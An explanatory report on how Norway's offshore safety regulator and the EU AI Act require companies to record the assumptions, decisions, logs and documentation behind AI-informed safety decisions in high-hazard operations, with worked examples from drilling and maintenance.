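# Making AI-informed decisions traceable in high-hazard operations: stated assumptions, decision records and follow-up

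## What the rule asks for and where it comes from

In Norway's oil and gas industry, companies must state the assumptions behind any decision that affects safety, in a form that someone can check later. This duty comes from section 11 of the Management Regulations, which apply to petroleum operations offshore and at certain plants on land. In 2025 the country's safety regulator told companies that section 11 also covers decisions they make with the help of artificial intelligence (AI). Section 11 is the clearest rule of its kind, and companies that face similar hazards elsewhere can borrow from it.

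The regulator is the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, or Havtil, a directorate under the Ministry of Energy. Besides petroleum, it oversees offshore wind, seabed minerals and the transport and storage of carbon dioxide (Bergh, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Safety*). Linn Iren Vestly Bergh leads Havtil's work on AI and was the case officer for its 2025 letter to companies.

### The text of section 11

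The English version of Havtil's *§ 11 Basis for making decisions and decision criteria* requires a company to make sure, before it decides, that it has considered health, safety and environmental issues "comprehensively and adequately". The company must have its decision criteria ready beforehand and base them on the objectives, strategies and requirements it has already set. It must also coordinate decisions across levels and areas to avoid unintended effects. Under the last paragraph of the section, the assumptions that form the basis for a decision "shall be expressed so they can be ...".

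Havtil's guidance explains the first of these duties. Adequate consideration means, for example, that the reports, data and analyses behind a decision are good enough for the purpose, and that the company has studied alternatives and their consequences and involved the relevant experts and user groups.

The requirement to fix criteria in advance matters more when an AI system informs the decision. A team that sees the recommendation first can easily settle on a threshold that the recommendation passes. If the team writes down what level of risk it will accept before seeing the recommendation, the recommendation can't influence the standard used to judge it.

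Section 11 does not refer to any particular technology. The official Norwegian text, Havtil's *Forskrift om styring og opplysningsplikt i petroleumsvirksomheten og på enkelte landanlegg (styringsforskriften)*, dates from April 2010, and section 11 has kept its present wording since January 2011. The last paragraph of section 11 requires a company only to make follow-up possible, whereas section 14, on staffing, requires the company to carry out the follow-up.

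### Decisions, records and logs

A high-hazard operation is work in which a failure can cause a major accident, such as offshore drilling, chemical processing or nuclear power. The people in charge constantly make operational decisions about whether to start, continue, change or stop the work. An operational decision is AI-informed when they base it partly on an AI system's output. They still make the decision, even if the output influenced them heavily.

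An assumption is something people take as true when they make a decision, but it may turn out false or stop being true. Follow-up means checking the stated assumptions after the decision and acting when one fails. Havtil also uses "follow-up" for its own supervision of companies.

Two kinds of document can later show how people made an AI-informed decision. A system log lists events that the AI system records automatically, such as inputs, outputs, times and software versions. In a decision record, people write down what they decided, who decided it, and on what basis and assumptions.

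Suppose a monitoring system estimates that a gas compressor is unlikely to fail in the next ninety days, and the maintenance manager postpones an overhaul. The log will contain the sensor readings, the estimate, the time and the model version, but not the manager's assumption that the compressor's load would stay the same. If control room operators raise the load three weeks later, every log entry will still be accurate, and nothing in the log would prompt anyone to reconsider the decision.

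If a company keeps a decision record but no log, the manager's note may cite a low risk of failure, but nobody can recover the figure behind that phrase or find out which version of the model produced it. The European Union's AI Act has a separate logging requirement for high-risk systems, so buying a system with good logs is not enough to satisfy section 11.

### Havtil's 2025 letter

On 21 May 2025 Havtil wrote to operators, rig owners and onshore plants about AI. According to the English version, *Follow-up of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2025), Havtil wrote because during audits it had often met decision-makers who knew little about how the law regulates AI, and because the industry had repeatedly asked for guidance.

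Havtil mainly argues that the existing regulations already apply to AI, and its letter created no new duties. The regulations are function-based: they set the result a company must achieve and let the company choose the means. They are also technology-neutral and based on principles of risk management. A duty to state assumptions therefore applies whether the analysis came from a spreadsheet, a consultant or a neural network. Most of the letter is a table that pairs selected provisions with examples of how companies might apply them to AI.

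There is a fair case for relying on old rules in this way. In a safety research conference paper, Havtil staff members Lootz, Bergh and Heide (2025) cite an official 2013 evaluation that found the Norwegian system had proved robust through large technological and structural changes. They credit mechanisms built into the regulations, such as technology qualification, in which a company uses set criteria and tests to show that new technology meets safety requirements in its real conditions of use.

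The weakness of neutral rules is that they offer little detail. In an October 2024 talk, *Oppfølging av KI og Human Oversight*, Bergh (2024) judged the regulations fairly well suited to AI but thought they probably lacked references to standards that would give companies enough guidance. So a company knows that it must state its assumptions but has no agreed list of those involved in using a machine-learning model.

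Havtil reads section 11 as covering both operational decisions made with AI and the decisions a company makes in managing the risks of AI itself. A decision to put a new monitoring model into service would presumably count, so the company would need to state the assumptions behind it too.

### Assumptions or decisions?

In the row on section 11, Havtil's reading differs slightly from the rule. The regulation requires a company to express its assumptions in a form fit for follow-up, while Havtil applies this requirement to decisions informed by AI. A translation error is the obvious suspicion, since Havtil warns on its website that the English translation is unofficial and that the Norwegian text settles any dispute.

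Havtil's Norwegian letter, *Informasjon om oppfølging av kunstig intelligens (KI)* (2025), uses the same phrase in both columns, *uttrykkes slik at de kan følges opp* ("expressed so that they can be followed up"). The subject is *forutsetninger* (assumptions) in one column and *beslutninger* (decisions) in the other.

The previous sentence does contain a translation slip. In the English version, decisions informed by AI must have the requisite quality, but the Norwegian applies this requirement to the *beslutningsgrunnlag*, the basis for a decision, meaning the data, reports and analyses that go into it. The Norwegian wording agrees with the guidance to section 11. A company working from the English might judge its decisions by how they turned out, when Havtil wants it to examine what went into them.

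*Forutsetning* is also broader than "assumption". Havtil's English text translates it as "premises" in the provision on analyses, and in ordinary Norwegian it can mean a condition that has to hold as well as a belief about the facts. A company that lists its uncertain estimates but leaves out a condition such as "two people on watch throughout" has probably read the word too narrowly.

The two wordings would produce different records. Under the regulation, the manager who postponed the compressor overhaul would write that the decision assumes an unchanged load, a vibration sensor calibrated since the last stop, and a model trained on data from similar machines. Someone else could check each assumption next month. Under a literal reading of the letter, the manager would record the new overhaul date, the model output used to choose it, and that the manager authorized the change. A colleague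 could then confirm that the overhaul took place on that date, but the company could fully comply without recording the assumption about the load.

Conversely, a list of assumptions that does not say which decision they support arguably meets the wording of section 11, but someone who finds that one of them has failed will not know what to change.

Where the wordings differ, the regulation prevails, because it is binding and the letter is guidance on it. Havtil probably never meant to replace one duty with the other. It prints the sentence on assumptions directly beside its own and asks companies to read the letter in the light of the regulations in force. Seven months earlier, in a talk about AI, Bergh had explained section 11 as making visible the conditions, assumptions and limits behind a decision. Most likely, Havtil shortened the rule and dropped an important word. Recording the decision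 alone does not satisfy the regulation, but a company that also lists the assumptions underneath satisfies both wordings with little extra work.

### How the industry uses AI

Havtil commissioned the fullest survey of AI in the Norwegian petroleum sector from DNV, a company that certifies and assesses industrial technology. *"State of the art" for responsible use of artificial intelligence* (Markussen, van der Meulen et al., 2024) sorts the applications by how much people leave to the machine.

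Most AI applications support decisions. They predict equipment failures, plan maintenance, monitor for breaches of safety requirements or suggest ways to save energy, and an engineer or operator decides what to do. In more autonomous applications, AI directly controls a process under human supervision, as when an automated drilling system adjusts its own parameters in real time. Full autonomy is rare. Lootz and colleagues give subsea inspection robots as one of the few examples.

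Some oil companies already use AI on a considerable scale. Equinor, Norway's largest, uses it to monitor more than 700 rotating machines through some 24,000 sensors, according to Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026). Its planning tools for wells and field developments generate thousands of alternatives, and specialists pick the most promising, as Offshore Engineer's *Equinor's AI Drive Yields $130M in Savings as Digitalization Advances* describes. Another operator, Aker BP, is extending a computer-vision system across its offshore drilling fleet, partly to spot signs that a well is becoming unstable, according to World Oil's *Aker BP expands deployment of AI-powered drilling surveillance technology* (2026).

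An assumption can enter a decision unnoticed when engineers choose from a planning tool's shortlist. They can judge the options on the list, but they also assume the tool was right to drop the others. Unless someone records that assumption, it will look as though the engineers compared every alternative themselves.

Most usefully for section 11, the DNV survey by Markussen and colleagues counts control and monitoring, advisory, planning and condition-monitoring systems as bearing on safety, alongside the dedicated safety systems that shut a plant down. They reason that wrong information from any of these systems can lead people to a wrong operational decision, which can lead to an accident. Strict standards govern the dedicated safety systems, so they did not expect AI there soon. They found few established standards for advisory and planning systems. AI is therefore arriving first where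 engineering standards do least to catch an error, and where a person decides how to act on the output before it affects the plant. Safety there depends a good deal on that decision and on what people write down about it.

They give three examples. A company may use AI to decide when to do maintenance, do it less often, and miss work that the equipment needed. It may use continuous monitoring to justify testing equipment less often, so that a dangerous fault stays hidden for longer. In a lifting or drilling operation, the AI's advice may be wrong for the particular situation in a way that is hard for the operator to notice.

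### Why Havtil urges caution

Markussen and colleagues expect that detecting errors, the last of these difficulties, will in many cases be the main challenge in using AI safely. A gas detector sets off an alarm when it senses gas, but a model that is given conditions outside its training data may simply produce another plausible number. Somebody then has to notice the error in time to act, by means that do not depend on the same system.

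Stated assumptions can help here because a person can check many of them without using the AI system, for example by reading a compressor's load on a gauge. But according to the DNV survey, bad data can mislead both the software and the operator, and process measurements alone will not reveal every unsafe condition. If someone checks an assumption against the same faulty sensor that fed the model, the assumption will seem to hold.

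There is little experience to learn from so far. Lootz and colleagues report that by mid-2025 the industry had no criteria for reporting incidents that involve AI. Companies had reported none to Havtil and kept no systematic count of their own, and no one had investigated such an incident in the petroleum industry in Norway or abroad. The absence of reports is weak evidence of safety, because without criteria companies could record a failure in which AI played a part as a maintenance error or a lapse by the crew.

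In other areas, the same industry has learned a great deal from things going wrong. Since 1999, Havtil and its predecessor have tracked near-misses and other warning events each year, and investigations of gas leaks and well incidents have shown which causes recur. Elisabeth Lootz and colleagues believe this learning contributed significantly to a long improvement in safety. Interviewed for Havtil's *Weak risk management of AI in high-hazard industry*, Lootz says that without incident reports on AI, the industry is missing important opportunities to learn.

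Since 2015, Norway's petroleum regulations have defined risk as the consequences of an activity together with the uncertainty attached to them. This means a company cannot call a risk low just because its calculated probability is low, if the calculation rests on little knowledge. Havtil concludes from this definition in its letter that the precautionary principle must apply to AI. A decision record should therefore include doubtful assumptions even when the numbers look reassuring.

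An AI model can also lose accuracy while its code stays the same, because the wells, machines or sensors that supply its data have changed since it was trained. Engineers call this model drift. Older equipment is more stable; a valve that passes inspection normally behaves the same way until it wears. With an AI model, the statement "the model is accurate for this equipment" can be true on the day of the decision and false six months later. Lootz and colleagues found that companies had so far paid limited attention to the maintenance that would prevent drift.

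Lootz and colleagues describe providers, the firms that develop or supply AI systems, that did not always tell buyers when they changed a product. Some failed to document which data they had used or which version was running. In some cases it was unclear whether the provider or the deployer, the company using the system, would maintain it. A deployer that does not know which model it has cannot properly state its assumptions about that model.

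Lootz and colleagues doubt many companies' assurance that a human will always be watching and can step in. They cite research showing that people who monitor automated systems for long periods lose track of the situation and become less able to intervene. They also found developers and managers who seemed unaware of this.

Some in the industry weigh the risks differently. Lootz and colleagues quote the head of a major operating company who thinks the biggest risk with AI is not using it, and who would like AI agents to monitor safety barriers because they can handle thousands of rules at once. Havtil accepts that AI can reduce risk. The two sides disagree about how much a company should have to know about a system before relying on it. The regulator has the stronger case for now, because nobody has the incident data that would show the systems to be safe.

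Lootz and colleagues draw on audits, meetings and studies since 2018, but they write of "some" projects and "many" experts without giving counts. Havtil also chooses its audits by risk, so the projects it sees may be worse than average. This evidence calls for some care, though later findings point the same way. In 2026 Havtil faulted Aker BP's use of mapping and analysis as a basis for decisions at its Yggdrasil development. PetroTimes' *Na Uy thanh tra việc ứng dụng AI trong ngành dầu khí* reports that Havtil is also widening its audits of AI after a survey found that many companies lacked a full picture of the AI systems they were developing, buying or using, including AI inside suppliers' products.

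This affects who answers for a decision when something goes wrong. If nobody wrote down that the overhaul could wait only while the load stayed the same, nobody had the task of watching the load. An investigator then cannot tell whether the manager misjudged the risk, the control room staff broke a condition they had never heard of, or the model was wrong. The people involved can each give an honest account that puts the fault elsewhere.

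## Working out which legal duties apply

An investigator settling such a dispute needs the AI system's documentation as well as the system log and the decision record. The documentation describes the system in general rather than any one run or decision. It covers what the system is for, what data its developers trained and tested it on, and where it performs badly.

For the postponed compressor overhaul, the documentation might show that the provider trained the model only on machines running at a steady load. Neither the log nor the manager's record would show this. The provider may well hold the documentation and also run the server that stores the log.

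No single law covers every part of making AI-informed decisions traceable. Norway's petroleum regulations deal with the documentation and the decision. The EU AI Act has detailed rules on documentation and logs, but none on the assumptions of the people who use the output. To work out its duties, a company must determine for each AI system where people use the output, whether the company is the provider or the deployer, and whether the Act classes the system as high-risk.

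### What the Norwegian rules require

Section 23 of the Framework Regulations, which apply alongside the Management Regulations, sets the general duty to keep documents. Under Havtil's *§ 23 General requirements for material and information*, a company must prepare and retain the material and information it needs to show that it plans and carries out its activities prudently. The authorities must be able to get this material in Norway, free of charge. The company sets its own criteria for what documentation is necessary, and the guidance discourages producing more.

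Havtil applies section 23 to AI in its 2025 letter. Whenever a company buys, upgrades or develops an AI system, it must make sure it has technical documentation, which may include information about the data, training, testing and validation. Havtil wants access to the documentation for audits and investigations.

Bought systems are the difficult case. The guidance allows a company to leave documents with a contractor, or abroad, if the authorities can get them within a reasonable time. An operator can therefore leave test reports with the contractor, but it needs a contractual right to obtain them, preferably one that continues after the contract ends. Lootz and colleagues found that some providers had not documented their data or versions, so the operator should also check that the documents exist before signing.

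Section 23 gives no retention period. In Havtil's Management Regulations, *§ 24 Organisation of material and information* requires a document that a company gives the authorities to show who issued and approved it, when, and whether it is final. According to the guidance, companies should also manage electronic information so that they can recreate it later, particularly information they made available to outside users at a given time. This is demanding for AI because a live risk estimate on a dashboard changes, and the company can recreate the figure a contractor acted on only if someone saved it.

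Section 16 of the Management Regulations covers the analyses that support decisions. Havtil's *§ 16 General requirements for analyses* requires a company to use recognised and suitable models, methods and data, and to make clear the purpose, conditions, premises and limitations of each risk analysis. "Recognised" means that the model was tested and validated before use. Suitability depends on the particular analysis, so a provider's successful tests on one field's wells do not show that the model suits a field with different geology.

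In the letter, Havtil interprets this as a duty to make visible the purpose of an AI model and the representativeness, validity and limitations of its data. Section 16 also requires a balanced presentation of results to the people who will use them. Under the guidance, these users include decision-makers, employees and their elected representatives. A screen that shows a green light without indicating uncertainty would be hard to defend. For risk analyses, Havtil requires an assessment of sensitivity and uncertainty under section 17.

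Havtil's letter cites only the first three paragraphs of section 16, but the fourth matters most for follow-up. It requires a company to set criteria for updating an analysis, or doing a new one, when conditions, assumptions or knowledge change. Havtil describes its list of provisions as incomplete, and the fourth paragraph has no exception for AI. The paragraph also complements section 11, because a company that states an assumption in a form someone can check should also decide how large a change would require revising the analysis. A new version of the model is an obvious reason to revise it.

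### Documentation and logs under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, imposes most of its record-keeping duties on providers and deployers of high-risk systems. *The EU AI Act*, by the Norwegian law firm BAHR, explains that an oil company counts as a system's provider if it builds the system and puts it into service under its own name. The same company can be the deployer of another system.

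A deployer can also become a provider under Article 25 by changing a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk. A company might buy a monitoring tool to reduce maintenance costs and later use its readings to justify testing a safety valve less often. The company would then be wise to check whether it has taken on the provider's duties.

Article 11 requires the provider to draw up technical documentation showing how the system complies with the Act, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep it for ten years. Small and medium-sized providers may use a simplified form. The documentation is for the authorities and the bodies that certify products, and the deployer has no general right to it. Under Article 13, the deployer receives instructions for use, which cover the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, the arrangements for human oversight and, where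 relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. A Norwegian operator may need more to satisfy section 23, and would have to ask for it in the contract.

Article 12 requires the provider to build the system so that it automatically records events throughout its lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks, monitor the system after it goes on the market and monitor its operation. Mahale (2026) points out in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that the Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification. For AI in critical infrastructure, the provider therefore largely decides how detailed the logs will be.

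Articles 19 and 26 require the provider and the deployer each to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. As Mahale observes, the documentation is kept for ten years, twenty times as long as a six-month log, and when a system draws on several outside services, it is possible that nobody holds the complete trace.

Six months is too short a time to keep logs for many operational decisions. If the maintenance manager postpones the overhaul by a year, the provider could lawfully delete the log before the overhaul takes place. A more sensible rule is to keep the log for as long as the decision stands and for some time after. A Norwegian company can adopt that rule as one of its own criteria under section 23. It should also copy the relevant entries from the provider's servers before the provider deletes them.

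Article 14 and the rest of Article 26 deal most directly with human decisions. Under Article 14, the provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively, including by understanding its limits, guarding against excessive reliance on it and overriding its output. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversight, monitor the system and report risks and incidents. Neither article requires anyone to record why they followed an output or what they assumed, so even a company fully covered by the Act would gain something from following section 11.

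### Whether offshore AI is high-risk

Under the Act, an AI system is high-risk only if it falls under the list of uses in Annex III or the product laws in Annex I. The severity of a possible accident does not alone determine the classification, so safety-related AI on an offshore platform is not automatically high-risk.

Point 2 of Annex III, on critical infrastructure, covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The list does not include oil, so AI used to produce oil does not fall under point 2, however great the danger of a blowout.

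It is harder to tell which gas operations are covered. "Supply" here also applies to water, heating and electricity, which suggests it means the networks that deliver these things to users. On that reading, an AI system that protects a gas pipeline is probably covered and one that advises on drilling an exploration well is not. Gas production is less clear because it comes before delivery, but a shutdown on a large field can reduce the supply within hours. This wording gives little support to the expectation that all offshore AI will be high-risk.

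The same wording covers other high-hazard operations unevenly. A nuclear power station fits point 2 fairly easily because it supplies electricity, but a chemical works does not, even if a leak there could kill as many people.

A system in a listed sector must also be a safety component. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, revised the definition of this term. A component qualifies if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety, or if its failure would endanger people or property. Systems used solely for purposes such as convenience or performance optimisation, in aspects unrelated to safety, do not qualify unless their failure would endanger health and safety.

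The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret the second test broadly. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* gives the example of software that optimises combustion in a household gas appliance. The software counts as a safety component because a failure could cause carbon monoxide to form, even though its provider may describe it only as a way to improve efficiency. A tool meant to save money by predicting compressor failures might count for similar reasons.

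According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, human involvement does not remove high-risk status under the draft guidelines, so a provider cannot avoid it merely by arguing that such a tool only gives advice and an engineer makes the decision. The provider could still dispute that bad advice by itself "endangers" anyone when a competent person decides whether to act on it. The DNV survey's reasoning, that wrong information leads to wrong decisions and these to accidents, favours the stricter view that it does.

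BAHR notes that an Annex III system is generally exempt from the high-risk rules if it performs only a narrow procedural task or double-checks a human decision without replacing it. The provider must document its assessment that the exemption applies. Because classification under Annex III depends mainly on the provider's stated purpose, a deployer should obtain the provider's classification and reasons in writing and compare them with how its own staff use the system.

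The Annex I route covers AI that is a safety component of a product regulated by certain EU laws, or is itself such a product, where the product needs third-party assessment. These laws include those on pressure equipment and equipment for explosive atmospheres, both of which are common offshore. An AI component in such equipment could therefore be high-risk even on a platform that produces only oil.

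Machinery used to be treated the same way, but the European Union has moved it to a separate part of Annex I. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's requirements for the system and the provider's duty to keep logs, but the list of articles to carry over omits Article 26, so the user of an AI-controlled crane at an onshore plant may have no duty under EU AI rules to keep its own logs. Similarly, the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes civil aviation rules.

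### When the EU duties begin

The high-risk duties for Annex III systems were due to start in August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 deferred them to 2 December 2027, and those for Annex I systems to 2 August 2028. The legislators said they did this because technical standards and national supervisory authorities were late. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to plan on a further extension if the standards are late again.

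Older systems may stay outside the Act for much longer. The high-risk rules apply to a system on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit was sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. Industrial sites keep equipment for decades, so a company could be using exempt systems well into the 2040s. People will probably argue over whether retraining a model on new data counts as a significant design change.

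The right to an explanation in Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. People who consider themselves adversely affected by a decision covered by the article can ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right covers decisions based on high-risk systems listed in Annex III, but expressly excludes critical infrastructure. An injured worker could not use it to find out how an advisory system influenced a decision to restart a gas pipeline. The worker might be able to use it for decisions based on software that allocates tasks among the crew, because employment is a separate area of Annex III.

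Mahale treats Article 86 as a right that people can already exercise, although nobody yet has to keep the logs that could support an answer. The right may have less effect for now, because the EU also deferred Article 6, which makes a system high-risk. Until December 2027, a deployer could argue that no system yet meets Article 86's high-risk condition. A good decision record would contain most of what Article 86 requires, which does not include an explanation of how the system arrived at its output.

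### The Act in Norway

None of these duties is part of Norwegian law yet. Norway is outside the EU but belongs to its single market through the European Economic Area (EEA), and the Act will take effect there only after the EEA states incorporate it and Norway passes its own legislation. According to a ministry note reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU legislation, incorporation requires a reservation under Article 103 of the EEA Agreement. In practice, Norway's parliament, the Storting, has to consent.

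The government sent a draft AI law out for consultation in June 2025 and received close to 150 responses. It missed its target of late summer 2026, and the ministry now hopes to put a bill before the Storting in spring 2027. BAHR thinks the law is unlikely to enter into force before mid-2027. *Europe's AI Delay Reaches Norway* (Teige, 2026) reports that the government opened another consultation on 30 October 2026, on the EU's amendments.

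It is also uncertain whether the Act will apply to the platforms, because Norwegian governments have long held that the EEA Agreement does not apply on the continental shelf. The Norwegian law could extend the rules there, but companies cannot be sure that it will.

A Norwegian company can nevertheless already come under the Act if people use its AI system's output in the EU, for example if an operations centre in Stavanger sends AI-based recommendations to a plant in Denmark. For a system that only informs decisions on a Norwegian platform, the relevant rules today are the petroleum regulations.

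### The missing standard for logs

There is little official guidance on what a good log contains. The EU relies on harmonised standards, technical documents that work as follows: a provider that follows one is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The first, EN 18286, appeared in October 2026, and Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) describes it as covering quality management systems under Article 17. Following it does not give providers a presumption of compliance for logging.

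A European draft standard on logging, prEN 18229-1, was open for comment until 20 August 2026. In requesting this standard, the Commission asked only that it cover everything in Article 12, which does not specify what most logs must contain. Mahale calls this delegation circular and adds that drafts at this stage are not public. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman asked for more openness in how the organisations concerned develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). ISO and IEC have been working on an international counterpart, ISO/IEC 24970.

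A company buying a system now will have to specify for itself what the system logs. It can reasonably ask for inputs, outputs, times and model versions, in a format it can export, and for notice before the provider deletes anything.

### Who must record what

The EU dates below apply within the EU and to companies elsewhere whose AI output is used in the EU. Where two dates appear, the earlier applies to Annex III systems and the later to Annex I systems.

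| Duty | Duty-holder | Object recorded | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management Regulations, section 11 | Company responsible for the activity | The human decision: its assumptions, in a form that allows follow-up | In force |
| Management Regulations, section 16 | Company responsible for the activity | The analysis: purpose, premises, limitations and criteria for updating | In force |
| Framework Regulations, section 23 | Company responsible for the activity | Documentation of the activity and its AI systems, open to the regulator | In force |
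| AI Act, Article 11 | Provider | Technical documentation of the system, kept for ten years under Article 18 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 12 | Provider | Automatic logs: the system must be able to produce them | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Instructions for use, supplied to the deployer | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Provider | No separate record: the design must allow human oversight | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
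| AI Act, Article 19 | Provider | Logs under the provider's control, kept for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployer | Logs under the deployer's control, kept for at least six months | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Explanation, on request, of the AI's role and the main elements of a decision; critical infrastructure excluded | 2 August 2026 |

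## Choosing which decisions to record

Section 11 applies to every decision that affects safety, but a drilling crew makes far more of these in a shift than anyone could write up. The company therefore has to choose which ones to record and how fully. It should consider how much harm a wrong decision could do and how soon people must act.

Whether a decision is worth recording depends on the harm it could cause. If an AI tool recommends a slow drilling speed and the crew loses an afternoon, the system log is probably enough. If a company relies on the tool's estimate to leave a safety valve untested for six months, somebody should write down why that seemed safe. A sensible threshold is to record any decision that, if wrong, could cause a major accident or weaken a safety barrier, meaning any equipment or procedure that prevents such an accident or limits its effects.

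Minor decisions can cross this threshold when they are repeated. One skipped inspection may not matter much. But if planners follow an AI tool's advice to skip one every week, they have in effect changed the maintenance programme, and the company should record that change as a decision.

### How much time people have

Yang and Haugen, in *Classification of Risk to Support Decision-making in Hazardous Processes*, distinguish the decisions people make when planning work from those they make while carrying it out. Planners have time to compare alternatives and assess the risks formally. People in the middle of a job usually recognise a familiar pattern, imagine what will happen next and take the first option that seems workable.

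A driller who decides this way has no list of alternatives to write down, and may be tempted to invent one afterwards if the form requires it.

The table below sorts decisions by the time available. A standing record is a decision record made once, in advance, for a decision that will recur.

| Decision | Time available | What to record at the time | What to prepare in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
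| Adopting an AI tool | Months | Full decision record, before the company commits itself | Criteria for accepting the tool |
| Planning a well | Weeks | Full decision record | Criteria for choosing between plans |
| Continuing with a weakened safety barrier | Hours | A few lines: the state of the barriers, the limit for stopping, and who is watching it | Rules on which barriers must always work |
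| Responding to an alarm | Seconds | Nothing beyond the system log, with a short note afterwards if someone overrode the system or crossed a limit | Standing record |

These times are only a guide. Some alarms warn of a slow change and leave an hour to think, so the person in charge can write a few lines, as they would for a weakened barrier.

### Planning weeks ahead

A team planning a well has time to record its criteria, the alternatives and its assumptions in full. This is especially useful when an AI system proposes something unfamiliar. For the third phase of Equinor's Johan Sverdrup field, AI produced a solution that nobody had considered and that saved $12 million, according to *Offshore*. Engineers have less experience of what tends to go wrong with a new design, so they should record how they checked it by other means.

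Plans also depend on other plans. Yang and Haugen describe an explosion at the Yerkes chemical plant in Buffalo. Staff found a leak in a tank's overflow line and decided the repair could wait until the next planned shutdown. They did not consider that another repair, due before then, involved welding. Sparks from the welding ignited vapour that had built up from the leak.

The decision to wait was safe only if nobody brought a source of ignition near the tanks. If staff had recorded this condition where the people scheduling the welding would see it, those people would have had a reason to object. An AI tool that predicts failures one machine at a time would not detect such a conflict, so the record should also cover other work due in the same period.

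The record should also separate the risk during a job from the risk after it. Yang and Haugen give the example of an offshore platform whose emergency shutdown valves leak and do not close reliably enough. Replacing them all would make the platform safer in the long run, but the work involves heavy lifting and opening up equipment, which carry considerable risk. The alternative is to maintain and test the old valves more often. If an AI tool ranks these options only by how reliable the valves will be afterwards, the planners themselves need to add the risk of the work and record that they did.

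### Continuing with a weakened barrier

When a barrier weakens during operations, the person in charge may have a few hours to decide whether work can go on. The risk analysis for the whole plant helps little here, because companies commonly update it every five years and it expresses risk as an average over a long period. *Decisions and decision support for major accident prevention in the process industries*, based on interviews and observation at a large plant that processes hazardous fluids and gas, concludes that average risk is less relevant to such decisions.

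Yang and Haugen illustrate the difference with maintenance that could release gas. The plant-wide analysis would use the average probability that the gas detectors fail. The manager usually knows whether the detectors are working today, and can record that instead of a probability.

This depends on the information reaching the manager. Havtil (2026), an order to Equinor about well-plugging work that does not concern AI, describes a September 2025 incident on the rig Deepsea Bollsta in which the crew carried out a cutting operation with, in practice, no barriers in place. Equinor had not made sure that the people planning and doing the work knew the state of the well's barriers. A shift manager without that knowledge could fill in a decision record carefully and still get the most important line wrong.

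Experienced managers already have a way of handling such decisions. In *Use of safety barriers in operational safety decision making* (2012), safety researcher Jan Hayes studied operations managers at a chemical plant, a nuclear power station and an air traffic control provider. These managers were the most senior people on shift and directly supervised the front-line staff. Hayes relied mainly on interviews, supported by observation and documents.

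When something abnormal happened, these managers set a limit on how far they would let the situation develop before they acted, which Hayes calls a "line in the sand". They set this limit for the particular situation, in addition to the formal operating limits. They based it on the state of the safety barriers rather than trying to work out the risk from first principles.

Suppose a shift manager at a chemical plant lets maintenance on a gas line continue although one gas detector has failed. The manager sets three conditions: the neighbouring detector must keep working, nobody may weld in the area, and work must stop if technicians have not replaced the failed detector by 6 p.m. Anyone on the shift can check these by looking at a panel, the work permits or a clock.

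A limit like this is already a checkable assumption, because it specifies what must stay true for the decision to stand and what people will do if that changes. The manager only has to write it down and sign it so that others can follow it up, as section 11 requires. If an AI system contributed, for instance by predicting that the neighbouring detector would last the day, the manager can add a line to record that.

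The manager also assumes that these are the right conditions, which nobody can check from a panel. For example, the neighbouring detector might work perfectly but sit upwind of the leak. Someone has to review the choice of limit afterwards, when there is time to think, and can do so only if the manager wrote it down.

Hayes's findings show how capable managers work, but they do not establish that limits of this kind prevent accidents. Hayes deliberately studied organisations where things usually go right, and the study has no comparison group of managers who did not set limits. The limits are still a good starting point for a record, because managers would be writing down something they have already worked out.

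### Responding in seconds

A driller responding to an alarm has no time to write, so the company has to record beforehand why it expects the response to work. This standing record should include the operating limits, how to respond when the work approaches a limit, who may override the automation, and the assumptions behind all of these.

Limits suit this purpose because people can see how close they are to reaching one. In drilling, companies set limits using the pore pressure, which is the pressure of the fluids in the rock, and the fracture pressure, at which the rock breaks. As Yang and Haugen point out, the risk grows as the readings approach the limits, so a crew can track the risk without calculating a probability.

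A standing record, prepared in advance, has to be used whenever writing one at the time would delay the response or distract someone from the work. It is also the only practical option when an AI system controls the process and a person supervises, because the person makes no separate decision until they intervene. But a company can prepare standing records only for situations it has foreseen. In any other situation, people should act first and write a short note afterwards.

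Most standing records of this kind will assume that a person can notice a problem and take over in time. That assumption failed on Askepott, a drilling rig on Norway's Oseberg field. The rig used Novos, a system made by NOV that links several automated drilling tools and gives the driller one set of screens for them. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway (now Havtil) audited the rig in 2022. According to its *Report after audit of Equinor and KCA Deutag Askepott Oseberg South* (2022), the companies expected the crew to monitor the automation and intervene when necessary, but in a number of cases the system did not present information in a way that let them do so effectively.

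Drillers had to enter related settings both in Novos and in the rig's existing control system, and the two displayed the same information differently. Many alarms in Novos had been active for a long time without anyone acknowledging them. Other suppliers' applications inside Novos could not use its alarm system, so the driller learned of faults in those applications only if the operations centre on land phoned.

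Crews on the Askepott rig switched to manual control when in doubt, or when the automation was too slow to meet their performance targets. But they knew little about the risks of switching, and KCA Deutag, the contractor that ran the rig, had cancelled a measure meant to deal with those risks. A standing instruction to take over manually whenever the automation failed would not have covered the danger of the takeover itself.

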